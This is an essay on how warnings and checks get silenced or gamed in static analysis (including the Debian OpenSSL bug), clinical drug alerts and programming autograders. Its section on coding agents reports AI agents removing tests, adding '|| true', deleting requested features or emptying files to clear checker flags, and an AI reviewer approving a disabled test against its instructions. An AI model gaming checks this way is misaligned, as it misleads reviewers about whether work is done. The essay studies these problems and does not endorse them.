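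The 30% figure comes from one company's experience with its customers, not from a published measurement of how trust changes as the rate rises. A vendor also has a reason to blame its users when they say its product is wrong. Still, the account includes many of the company's own mistakes, such as a version of the tool that caused a customer's computer to delete all its files.

Managers had a different reason to resist correct reports. One company used a version of Coverity that found about 2,400 errors, and the company fixed about 1,200 of them over time. It then upgraded to a better version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work. Some companies therefore never upgraded, or never did so just before a release, when finding more bugs would have been most useful. Others upgraded and then went back to the old version.

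This caution was partly sensible. Companies with more than about 1,000 reported bugs often recorded the existing ones and fixed only new ones, since changing old code that works may break it. Unless a company cannot handle more reports, refusing a better version of the checker is harder to justify, because refusing only keeps faults that are still in the program off the manager's graph.

Coverity changed its tool to suit these users. It abandoned some checks because their reports were hard to explain to many customers. For many years these included checks for concurrency errors, which the company could find without too much difficulty. Such errors occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Coverity also tried to keep the set of reported bugs from changing by more than 5% with each new version, which ruled out whole classes of improvement.

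Users learn which reports they can dismiss, and the vendor stops producing the ones they dismiss. This is reasonable for the vendor, since a report that everybody ignores won't get a bug fixed. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend that analysers adapt to a project's own naming and style instead of imposing general rules. It becomes a problem when people dismiss a warning because it is difficult. Removing that warning makes the tool look more precise, but a pass then covers fewer kinds of fault, and a user who sees only the pass can't tell.

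### How clearing a warning broke Debian's keys

In 2006, a Debian maintainer broke OpenSSL's random number generator while clearing warnings from Valgrind. Valgrind checks programs as they run, so it isn't a static analyser, but users of either kind of tool would recognise his problem. Cox's *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* includes enough of the code to show where the reasoning failed.

OpenSSL generates unpredictable numbers by mixing data into a pool. The function `RAND_add` puts data into the pool, and `RAND_bytes` takes random numbers out. To fill the pool, OpenSSL sets aside a block of memory (100 bytes in Cox's simplified version) and reads random data into it from the operating system. It then passes the whole block to `RAND_add`, along with the number of bytes it received. If it received only 60, the other 40 hold whatever was in memory before. Mixing them in does no harm,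 but Valgrind correctly reports that the program has used uninitialized memory.

Before `RAND_bytes` writes random numbers into a program's block of memory, it mixes the block's old contents into the pool. Programs usually supply a block they haven't filled, so this step caused most of the warnings. The setting that turns it off is named after Purify, a commercial tool similar to Valgrind.

Both functions mix in data with the same line of code, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j)`. The line is unnecessary in `RAND_bytes`, but in `RAND_add` it adds the operating system's random data to the pool. Valgrind reported where the program used the uninitialized memory, which could be far from the code that should have initialized it.

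The maintainer had a good reason to want the warnings gone. They appeared whenever a developer ran Valgrind on a program that relied on OpenSSL, and they could hide warnings about that program's own faults. On 1 May 2006, he posted the two lines to the OpenSSL mailing list without naming the functions that contained them. He suggested removing both, and added that this might reduce the randomness the pool received.

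A little over three hours later, someone who was apparently an OpenSSL developer supported removing the lines if that helped with debugging. The next morning, a second person reported building OpenSSL with the Purify setting and then debugging a program without a single warning from OpenSSL code. This reply contained most of a safe solution, since the setting removed only the dispensable line. But its author also supported the maintainer's proposal, and the maintainer removed both lines.

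One of Cox's readers later objected that "if it helps with debugging" is not permission to change the version everyone uses. Cox replied that he hadn't noticed this interpretation, but agreed that the discussion could have been about a temporary change.

After the edit, `RAND_add` put nothing into the pool but kept updating OpenSSL's estimate of how much randomness the pool held. `RAND_bytes` is supposed to return an error when that estimate is too low, but the estimate relied on the amounts that other parts of the program reported adding, so the check passed despite the empty pool.

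The process ID still varied, so 32,767 keys of a given type and size remained possible. An attacker could generate them all, yet there was just enough variety to hide the fault. Cox thinks people would have noticed much sooner if every machine had produced the same key.

Comparing keys from different machines would have exposed the problem. If all 32,767 keys were equally likely, a set of about 210 would more likely than not contain a duplicate. But people had little reason to compare them. According to a comment on Cox's article, Luciano Bello found the fault by accident when he needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting the same ones.

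The maintainer rejected the first reporter's correct fix, for a reason Cox calls wrong but reasonable. Editing the one shared line would clear every warning, whereas fixing the causes meant finding every place that passed in a partly filled block.

Cox suspects that the OpenSSL developers answered the maintainer's mailing list question without looking at the code to see which lines he meant. If so, they were judging from the same two lines as he was, and asking them didn't make up for what he didn't know.

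### Coding agents that clear their own flags

Coding agents, AI systems that edit and run code with little supervision, now handle many of these warnings. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns reviewers of pull requests (proposed changes waiting for approval) that some agents get past failed checks by removing tests or skipping static analysis. Others add `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command count as successful even when tests fail. GitHub advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the checks unless its author can justify it. It doesn't estimate how often agents weaken checks, and the available measurements are mixed.

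Some agents suppress warnings because their designers told them to. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a system that decides whether each warning from the analyser SonarQube is real, then repairs the code or adds a suppression. The system ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. Of 1,000 warnings, it judged 304 false and silenced 303 of them. One of the system's developers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found that 19 of the warnings were real.

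The system approves a change if the program builds, the warning disappears without a new one replacing it, and the tests pass. A suppression comment will almost always meet these conditions, whether or not the warning was real, so the approval step doesn't protect against wrongly suppressing a warning. The 19% error rate may not apply to ordinary use, because the hand-checked sample contained one warning for each of 291 rules, however rare the rule was.

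TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, checks that each value in a program has the expected type, such as a number or a piece of text. Labeling a value `any` turns off most of that checking for it, so, like a suppression comment, it can silence warnings. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all involving types. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for the people.

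Agents may use `any` to get code past the type checker, but the ninefold difference doesn't prove it. They also used two to three times as many other advanced type features, which suggests that their changes were larger or of a different kind. One agent, GitHub Copilot, removed `any` more often than it added it. The data also date from October 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since.

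Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested more recent models directly. She planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, such as code for storing data that depended on code for web pages. Three Claude models of different sizes each tried to repair every pull request five times in each of three conditions, one without a checker and two with a commercial checker that located the violations. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the violation disappeared because the model removed the new feature, usually by deleting its file.

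| Model | No checker | Checker that ignores deletions | Checker that flags deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (largest) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Deleting a feature removes the violation, but the person who asked for the feature wouldn't consider that a repair. If success meant only that the violation was gone, Fable would have had an 80% success rate without a checker, but its actual repair rate was 45%. Fable deleted features most often when it had no flags to clear, so the checker can't have caused the behaviour. An instruction to fix any problems was enough to produce it. In the middle column, where agents cleared flags and the checker didn't object to the method, the three models removed the feature in 65 of 375 runs.

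Flagging deletions cut that number to 9, but agents still took other shortcuts. The check didn't cover emptied files, and in one run Haiku emptied the file instead of deleting it. In two of the Python pull requests, some agents kept the file but deleted the new data-checking code inside it, which satisfied the rule and left the feature useless. Across the whole study, this happened in 21 runs that the first round of scoring had counted as repairs.

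An incomplete list of flags could also do harm. One pull request had four faulty calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one. In four of its five runs, Haiku corrected only that call, although it had fixed all four calls every time it worked without the checker. The two larger models avoided the problem by fixing the function itself.

Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents could not compile code or run tests, so the exact rates may not hold in ordinary work. The agents, tasks and instructions were the same in the last two columns, so the difference between them is still good evidence that deletion depends on what the checker measures.

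Evidence from merged code is less alarming about tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examines 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects and compares those with detectable agent involvement to those without. Pull requests with agent involvement had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests and 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying them, and they added tests more often. If agents routinely deleted tests to get their work accepted, one would expect higher odds of deletion. The sample includes only merged pull requests, however, so it would miss any deletions that reviewers rejected.

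A test can also become weaker without being deleted. Programmers often replace part of a program with a mock, a simple stand-in that gives fixed answers, so that they can test another part separately. This is good practice in moderation, but a test that mocks too much may pass even when the real parts don't work together. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' commits to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of other developers' commits. Within the same projects, the shares were 36% and 28%. These figures don't measure how many of the mocks were excessive.

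Whether any of this matters in practice depends partly on reviewers, who do not seem to be accepting agents' work without scrutiny. Lee and colleagues found that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' TypeScript pull requests and rejected 42.6%. For pull requests by people, the figures were 25.3% and 2.6%. The agents' overall acceptance rate is higher only because most of the people's pull requests had no decision either way. Among those with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's.

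Changes to the checks may get less scrutiny. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examines agents' pull requests that change both a program and the infrastructure for building and deploying it, which can include the automated checks. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of them were merged without a recorded human review. Some maintainers may have looked at the change without leaving a comment, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out about review records in general. The same study found that other AI systems were the only reviewers for 57.63% of agents' pull requests that had a recorded review.

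An AI reviewer can be persuaded to approve a suppression, much as a colleague can. In a scenario from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a failing test is delaying the release of a puzzle game, and the release owner asks Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling it. Opus refuses because that would leave the game's answer checker with no tests. The release owner then proposes disabling only the failing line, with a note to fix it later, and Opus agrees, even though its instructions forbid any change to the tests. A careful developer might have defended this suppression, since the disabled line is itself faulty and no player would receive a wrong mark because of it.

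## Supplying the required reason in clinical alerts

Prescribing software, unlike most static analysers, often asks for a reason when someone dismisses a warning, and some hospitals won't let a clinician go ahead without one. Having to give a reason may make clinicians reconsider, and it leaves a record for pharmacists and researchers. But the software accepts false reasons as readily as true ones, so a clinician can simply choose any reason that leads to the next screen.

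### From the order to the reason

A doctor might want to add verapamil for a patient who already takes digoxin, a heart medicine that becomes toxic at slightly too high a dose. Verapamil can raise the level of digoxin in the blood, but the combination can be reasonable if someone then measures that level. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the alerts that such a doctor might have seen at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals.

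When the doctor enters the order, the software checks the new drug against the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 drug interaction rules. The rules have three levels. At level 1, for life-threatening interactions, the doctor has to stop one of the drugs before going on. At level 3, for the least serious interactions, a note appears but doesn't interrupt the doctor.

Level 2 covers interactions that are likely to cause serious injury but that a doctor may sometimes have to accept. An alert window describes the interaction and often suggests what to do. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, but to override it must choose a reason from a list: will monitor as recommended, will adjust dose as recommended, patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, or other. The doctor can also order a follow-up blood test at this point.

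The order then goes through, whether or not the doctor has arranged a digoxin test. The log records the same reason for a doctor who arranges the test, one who means to but forgets, and one who picks the first reason on the list to get back to the patient.

### Why a high override rate proves little

Clinicians override most alerts, and reviewers have to read patients' records to find out how many of those overrides were justified. The table compares three places where reviewers did this.

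| Alerts | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| All drug alerts, two hospitals in Riyadh | 95% | 79% |
| Alerts about drugs and kidney function, American outpatients | 78% | 29% |
| Allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, American inpatients | 73% | 60% |

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) report the Riyadh figures and cite the inpatient figures in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The kidney figures are from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Clinicians in Riyadh overrode the largest share of alerts, and their overrides were the easiest to defend.

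The reviewers used different criteria, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the kind of alert matters a great deal. Almost 80% of the Riyadh alerts warned about duplicate drugs. A doctor prescribing 9 milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths and could get several duplicate-drug warnings for one ordinary prescription. At the American inpatient hospital, reviewers judged 98% of the duplicate-drug overrides appropriate, but only 2% of overrides where the software had suggested a different medicine because of the patient's kidneys.

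A low override rate is not reassuring either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports a review of 382 alerts, of which only 28 were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts is probably lower than usual. Physicians did not override 182 of the alerts, and at least 154 of those must have been irrelevant. A physician who follows an irrelevant alert may deprive a patient of a useful drug, but this would count as a success if overrides were the only measure.

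The log can also show only an override when the physician responded well to the alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a physician may override an alert but later stop the other drug or order a heart tracing in response to it.

Inappropriate overrides may still harm patients. In six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, reviewers found possible or definite drug injuries after 16.5% of inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7% of appropriate ones. Most of these injuries had other possible causes, and patients whose doctors override alerts inappropriately may be at greater risk anyway, but the gap is large.

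### Promised tests that never happened

Slight and colleagues tested whether prescribers did what they had promised in their reasons for overriding alerts. Their study is the most direct evidence on nominal compliance in medicine. They started with 24,849 level 2 alerts from 2009 to 2011, about 60% of which prescribers had overridden. Among prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts, they selected the 62 with the highest override rates and randomly sampled eight overrides from each, for a total of 496.

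A physician and a pharmacist first judged whether each override was acceptable in principle. They rejected 158, mostly because the two drugs together were too dangerous. For the other 338, a pharmacist searched the patient's record for evidence that the stated reason was true. A physician checked 80 of these records independently and mostly agreed.

| Reason given | What the reviewers looked for | Found |
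|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The right test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | A changed dose or, if the alert gave no dose, monitoring and any change it called for | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | Enough time on the newer drug | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | A possible reason in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

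The time limit for ordering a test depended on the drug, with three days for methotrexate and two weeks for digoxin. The reviewers found no order within the limit in nearly two-thirds of the cases where prescribers had promised monitoring.

When prescribers chose "other" and left the explanation blank, their notes usually contained a plausible reason, though these prescribers look the most careless. Comparing blank explanations with promises of a test is a little unfair, because finding some possible reason is easier than finding one particular test. Still, a manager who followed up on the blanks and trusted the promises would have been checking the wrong responses. Promises may also fare worse because someone still has to order the blood test, whereas whether a patient has tolerated two drugs is already settled when the alert appears.

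The records don't show whether a prescriber forgot to monitor or never meant to. Some patients may also have been tested at a clinic outside the hospital network. But forgetting should have been fairly easy to avoid, since prescribers could order a test when they overrode the alert. The hospitals had also spent years removing false alarms from this system, so its users had less excuse than most for ignoring it.

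The 36% should not be applied to clinicians in general, because Slight and colleagues deliberately chose the people who overrode alerts most often in one network, and the data are now about 15 years old. The study does show that a group of prescribers could routinely give a respectable reason without taking the action it described, and that nobody would know without reading the charts.

The study gives less support to the idea that the habit grows with experience. Slight and colleagues report that staff physicians, the more experienced group, were less likely to carry out the intended action. They did so in 67 of 143 cases (47%), compared with 49 of 59 (83%) for nurses and 33 of 34 (97%) for medical assistants. But residents, who are doctors still in training, did so in only 21 of 39 (54%). The difference seems to be between doctors and other staff rather than between levels of experience.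 There were only seven residents and five medical assistants, and the groups may have prescribed different drugs.

### Reasons that say nothing

Some of the reasons logged at other hospitals can be doubted without checking a patient's chart. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of interaction alerts from ten American sites. Clinicians overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts. Two sites always required a reason. At the other eight, clinicians gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides.

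Each menu offered between 3 and 100 reasons. Of the 177 reasons across all sites, 89 were unrelated to drug interactions, often because a site used one menu for every kind of alert. A doctor warned about a drug interaction could answer "Patient is NOT pregnant" or "Barrett's esophagus". Clinicians chose these unrelated reasons 84,911 times, in about 4% of the overrides that included a reason.

That 4% is close to a minimum for careless answers, because a reason can be relevant and still be untrue. About 40% of the reasons given, the largest category, were promises to monitor or take precautions. Only one site let clinicians carry out such a promise from the alert, and only for a few interactions. At the other sites, they had to leave the alert and place a separate order.

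In Riyadh, doctors who overrode an alert chose from a menu and could then type an explanation. Alsaidan and colleagues found that doctors typed anything in only 0.3% of overrides, and that 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". In about four-fifths of all overrides, the menu choice gave no reason either. Doctors chose "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert, in 43% of overrides and "No Overridden Reason Selected" in another 38%.

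Yet the reviewers judged most of the Riyadh overrides they examined to be appropriate. A doctor who types "CCCC" at a ninth pointless duplicate warning may be right about the drug. A meaningless entry shows that the form failed to collect a reason, but not whether the doctor had one.

False entries are worse than empty ones because somebody may rely on them. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, interviewed staff in the internal medicine department of a Dutch hospital. One physician described a pop-up that had also appeared four weeks earlier and required new data before allowing a prescription. To get past it, the physician said, "You are just going to make it up." A nurse described entering 9.59 pm for a catheter bag emptied at 11 because the software closed the day at 10. The nurse thought the difference was harmless,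 and it may well be. The researchers heard about both practices only in interviews, so they can't say how common either is.

According to *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015), pharmacists who review orders often find prescribers' reasons ambiguous. A menu can also misrepresent what prescribers think. When a hospital prescribing system with a menu was compared with one that had a blank box and used the same database of interactions, the reasons matched in only 46% of cases. Physicians with the blank box often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why, which the menu gave prescribers no good way to do.

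### Testing the fatigue explanation

Clinicians may give empty reasons because they are worn out by alerts, but a study of New York clinicians by Ancker and colleagues offers only limited support for this. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, but this figure compares averages across clinicians rather than tracking how each clinician responded as reminders increased. Doctors whose patients trigger many reminders may also differ in other ways. In the same analysis, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues didn't expect this and suspect an unmeasured difference between patients.

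The clinicians in the study do not seem to have learned, reminder by reminder, that they could dismiss alerts without consequence. If they had, a new reminder should have worked best in its first months and then become less effective, but only one of the six new reminders did. It recommended flu vaccination for patients over 65, and its decline may reflect that many patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Two others slowly became more effective for six months and then slowly less so, and three showed no clear trend.

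This is evidence against a simple account of gradual learning, but the clinicians may have formed the habit earlier. They typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they might have decided how to treat reminders in general long before a new one appeared, and would then treat it the same way from its first day. Acceptance of drug alerts could hardly have declined, because the typical clinician accepted almost none of them. A better test would follow new clinicians from their first week with the software.

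Clinicians' responses to repeated drug alerts could reflect triage as well as habit, as with repeated reminders. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time it appeared for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats that year. When they accepted it the first time, they overrode 58.4% of the repeats.

Interviews support gradual learning more than the logs do. A nurse in the Dutch hospital said that the allergy pop-up came so often that "at a certain point, you don't even read" it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician reported having no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. If clinicians who have stopped paying attention to alerts commonly report no fatigue, surveys of fatigue will miss those who ignore alerts most.

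### Reasons that colleagues can read

A reason chosen from a menu usually goes into a log that few people will ever see. Researchers in Boston and Los Angeles tried asking clinicians for a reason that other clinicians could read. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the plan for their trial, which concerned antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu. Viruses cause most such infections, so antibiotics seldom help.

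When a clinician ordered an antibiotic and entered one of these diagnoses, an alert summarised the guideline and prompted the clinician to type a justification, with no menu to choose from. The justification went into the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, a note that no justification had been given would appear there instead. Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic did not have to give a justification. The alert did not appear for patients with certain other illnesses that might make the guideline unsuitable.

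The researchers randomly assigned 47 practices, with 248 clinicians, to receive this alert, either of two other measures, a combination, or none. One of the other measures suggested alternative treatments. The other was a regular email that compared clinicians' prescribing with that of their best-performing peers. It told those outside the top group that they were prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics.

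Over 18 months, antibiotic prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of the relevant visits in practices with the justification alert. It also fell in practices with no intervention, from 24.1% to 13.1%. The alert's own effect was about 7 percentage points, rather than the 18 that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. That reduction is still substantial, and random assignment makes the result far stronger evidence than any override log.

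Much of the effect faded after the alerts stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that over the next year, the rate in the justification practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the rate in the practices without any intervention fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from about 8 points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians who had received the peer emails still did better than the comparison group.

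All the clinicians had been taught the guidelines at the start, and Persell and colleagues had designed the alert assuming that ignorance was not the main problem. The alert therefore seems to have changed what clinicians did while it was in place without adding much to their understanding. During that time, it still benefited patients who would otherwise have received a useless antibiotic.

This demand for a reason seems to have worked better than a list headed by "will monitor" partly because the easiest way past the antibiotic alert was to cancel the antibiotic, which was usually also the right decision, whereas the easiest way past an interaction alert is to pick a reason and carry on. Clinicians also knew that colleagues might read what they wrote, and the success of the peer emails suggests that reputation matters to them. Under the earlier decision rule, a visible justification makes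 it feel worse to ignore the checker, while a menu mostly adds a click. The trial didn't compare written reasons with a menu, though, so it can't show how much each feature contributed.

The justifications need not be very informative. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, examined 560 of them from later pilot studies of opioids, risky combinations of medicines and unnecessary tests in older people. Some were careful explanations, but others said only "anxiety" or "discussed", and the average length was 29 characters. Three physicians rated whether each reason was clinically appropriate. They judged 29% appropriate and 6% inappropriate, and were uncertain about the other 65%. In about a third of encounters, clinicians gave no reason and accepted the sentence saying so.

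Asking for a visible reason can improve decisions even when the reason would not convince a reader. But notes of these reasons would give an organisation poor evidence of sound judgement.

Clinicians can also avoid an alert by changing the diagnosis that triggers it. *Unintended consequences of a quality measure for acute bronchitis* (2012) describes a measure that used diagnosis codes to assess antibiotic prescribing. Over three years, the share of bronchitis visits recorded under a neighbouring code, for bronchitis not specified as acute or chronic, rose from 1.5% to 84.6%. Clinicians kept prescribing antibiotics at more than 80% of those visits. Performance on the measure improved greatly, but the odds of an antibiotic for bronchitis under either code fell by only 12%. The codes don't show whether anyone changed them to improve the score, which would have risen either way.

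The antibiotic trial covered both codes, so switching between them would not have avoided the alert. A clinician could still have written "sinusitis", for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. The total number of visits with the targeted diagnoses rose from 14,753 before the trial to 16,959 during it, so there was no large-scale shift to other diagnoses. However, this total combines all the practices and could hide some relabelling in those with the alert.

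### Blocking the order

A hospital can avoid false reasons by using hard stops, which are alerts that clinicians can't override, like the level 1 alerts in Slight and colleagues' hospitals. Wright and colleagues note that hard stops are rare, even for severe interactions.

A 2010 trial by Strom and colleagues shows both the attraction and the danger. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either usual practice or an alert that was almost a hard stop. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the usual-practice group.

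The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two the warfarin, even though the alert was a great success by the usual measure. Clinicians with a good reason to override it had become harder to distinguish from those without one, and the alert obstructed both groups. Four patients are too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere, but they are enough to show that a high rate of obedience can include cases where obeying was wrong.

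A block that gives way when someone enters data has a different weakness, because people can invent the data, as the Dutch physician did.

### Removing alerts and making reasons count

Another approach is to get rid of the alerts that clinicians are right to ignore. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran a competition called Clickbusters, in which staff adopted alerts, reviewed them and fixed or removed the bad ones. In two rounds they reviewed 84 of 419 alerts and cut the number that appeared each week by more than 70,000, or about 15%. This count doesn't measure whether clinicians paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

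Ancker and colleagues cite a study of a children's hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant ones. Removing alerts that people always override lowers the rate by itself, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became more careful. Hospitals can also lose the benefit of adjusting their alerts quickly. When a Boston hospital replaced its own carefully adjusted system with a commercial one, the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

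Pruning depends on knowing which alerts are bad, and override rates are a poor guide. Judged by those rates, the kidney alerts would be an obvious candidate for removal, but reviewers thought most of the overrides they examined were wrong. The logged reasons help only somewhat, because clinicians, like Coverity's users, sometimes call a warning false when it isn't. At one hospital, reviewers examined overrides that prescribers had explained as "inaccurate warning". They found 40 of 48 overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but none of 15 overrides of interaction alerts.

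This matters more if software decides which alerts to remove. One proposed remedy for alert fatigue listed in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* is a machine-learning system that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses them accordingly. Such a system could spare an expert hundreds of pointless interruptions. But if it were trained only on responses, it would also learn to hide the kidney alerts from the doctors who most often dismiss them wrongly, and reviewers would then find no override in the log. Training it on reviewers' judgements or patient outcomes would be safer, but those data cost much more to collect.

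Hospitals could also keep the alert and have the selected reason trigger the action it describes. Choosing "will monitor" for digoxin could order the blood test, with a date based on the dose and the patient's kidney function. Wright and colleagues recommend alerts that let clinicians take such steps directly. Even a prescriber who picked the top option without reading it would then have ordered the test. Someone would still have to review the result and know how to respond.

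## Trying changes until the grader accepts them

When a doctor overrides an alert, the software accepts any reason the doctor picks from the menu. An autograder is harder to satisfy because it tests the student's program. But a student who can keep resubmitting can learn which changes raise the score without understanding why.

### How a score can guide a search

*A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (Frankford, Antensteiner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a student's program is usually checked. A server compiles the program, translating it into a form the computer can run, and then runs the teachers' unit tests. Each test gives one part of the program a particular input and checks the result.

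Suppose an exercise asks for a program that calculates how many eight-seat tables a caterer needs for a given number of guests. A correct program divides the number of guests by eight and rounds up. The grader tries 5, 10, 19 and 31 guests, for which the right answers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 tables, and returns only a score. The table shows four submissions by a student who never thinks about the guests left over.

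| Submission | What the program does after dividing by 8 | Answers for 5, 10, 19 and 31 guests | Score | Answer for 16 guests (not tested, should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rounds down | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0% | 2 |
| Second | Rounds to the nearest whole number | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Third | Rounds to the nearest whole number, then adds 1 | 2, 2, 3, 5 | 50% | 3 |
| Fourth | Rounds down, then adds 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 3 |

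The second submission scored higher than the first, so the student built on it by adding 1. That didn't help, so the student went back to rounding down but kept the added 1, and got full marks. The final program orders one table too many whenever the guests exactly fill the tables, a case the first program got right even though it scored 0%.

A teacher who had thought about exact fits could have exposed the fault with a single test, using a multiple of eight guests. If the teacher had picked guest numbers at random, about one in eight would have been a multiple of eight, so four tests would all have missed the fault about 59% of the time. Bringing that below 5% would have taken 23 tests.

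Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence that the program is correct. Suppose each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing all the tests by luck. If a student submits 20 different wrong programs and their chances are independent, at least one will pass about 64% of the time. Real guesses are not independent, but a student who keeps the higher-scoring ones should usually have a better chance of passing than one who guesses blindly.

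Students can have good reasons to submit often. A student who suspects that exact fits are the problem and submits a program to find out is running an experiment. Unlike a student who is guessing, this student could say beforehand what result to expect, but a submission log doesn't record that. Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay (2025) allowed unlimited attempts in an engineering course, and they acknowledge in *Coding Competency and Confidence to Prepare for Opportunity* that they don't know whether students thought about the feedback or kept guessing until they got full marks.

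### Penalising a drop in the score

Someone who changes a program without understanding it will often make it worse. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues tried to discourage this in their third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia by penalizing students for every drop in their score (*Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, 2021). They thought students were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts". Students worked in pairs on a program of about a thousand lines, which the grader checked with 42 tests.

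Under the new rule, whenever a pair's score dropped, they permanently lost half the difference. If their score fell from 89% to 87%, for example, they could finish with no more than 99%. The teachers forgave each pair's worst drop. The table compares the first part of the project in the term before the penalty and in the next term.

| | No penalty (163 pairs) | Penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
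| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2% |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

These are large changes, but the penalty may not have caused all of them. The two groups of students took the course in different terms and were not randomly assigned. When the teachers introduced the penalty, they also dropped a limit of one grading request every 12 hours and stopped grading students on test coverage, meaning how much of the program their own tests ran. Dropping the limit should have made it easier to rely on the grader, so it probably worked against the reduction. Dropping the coverage grade took away a reason to write tests. Many students then stopped handing their tests in, so the researchers couldn't judge whether the tests had improved.

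The submission counts are also less comparable than they look. In the first term, pairs shared unfinished code through the same system that graded it, and Baniassad and colleagues counted these uploads too because they could not separate them from requests for a grade. They defend this by arguing that every upload returned some feedback and could raise the final grade. But once pairs lost marks when their score dropped, they had a good reason to share half-finished work somewhere else. Some of the fall in submissions, and perhaps more of the fall in lower-scoring ones, may come from pairs sharing code elsewhere rather than from less guessing.

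The students' accounts support the penalty more strongly. Of the 241 who answered an anonymous survey (nearly everyone), 163 said they had become more cautious and 83 said they had tested their own programs more. One wrote that in earlier courses they had just made changes and let the autograder test them. The students knew why their teachers had introduced the penalty, though, and some may have given the answers they thought the teachers wanted.

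The penalty also stopped some students from improving their work. Twelve pairs said they had settled for 90% to 95% because trying for a perfect score wasn't worth the risk. None of them had lost any marks yet, so their first drop would have carried no penalty. One otherwise strong pair waited so long to submit that they missed the deadline. About a fifth of the students mentioned stress.

These cases explain little of the ten-point fall in the mean grade. Even if all twelve pairs would otherwise have reached 100%, and the late pair lost a perfect score, they account for less than two points. The penalties averaged about another one and a half points. The remaining seven points or so must come mostly from a minority of pairs who did much worse than their predecessors, because the median hardly moved.

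Baniassad and colleagues suspect that students had been inflating the earlier grades by gaming the grader and that the lower grades are more accurate, though they call this conjecture. The weaker pairs may equally have lost feedback that was helping them learn. A separate test of what both groups understood could have distinguished between these explanations.

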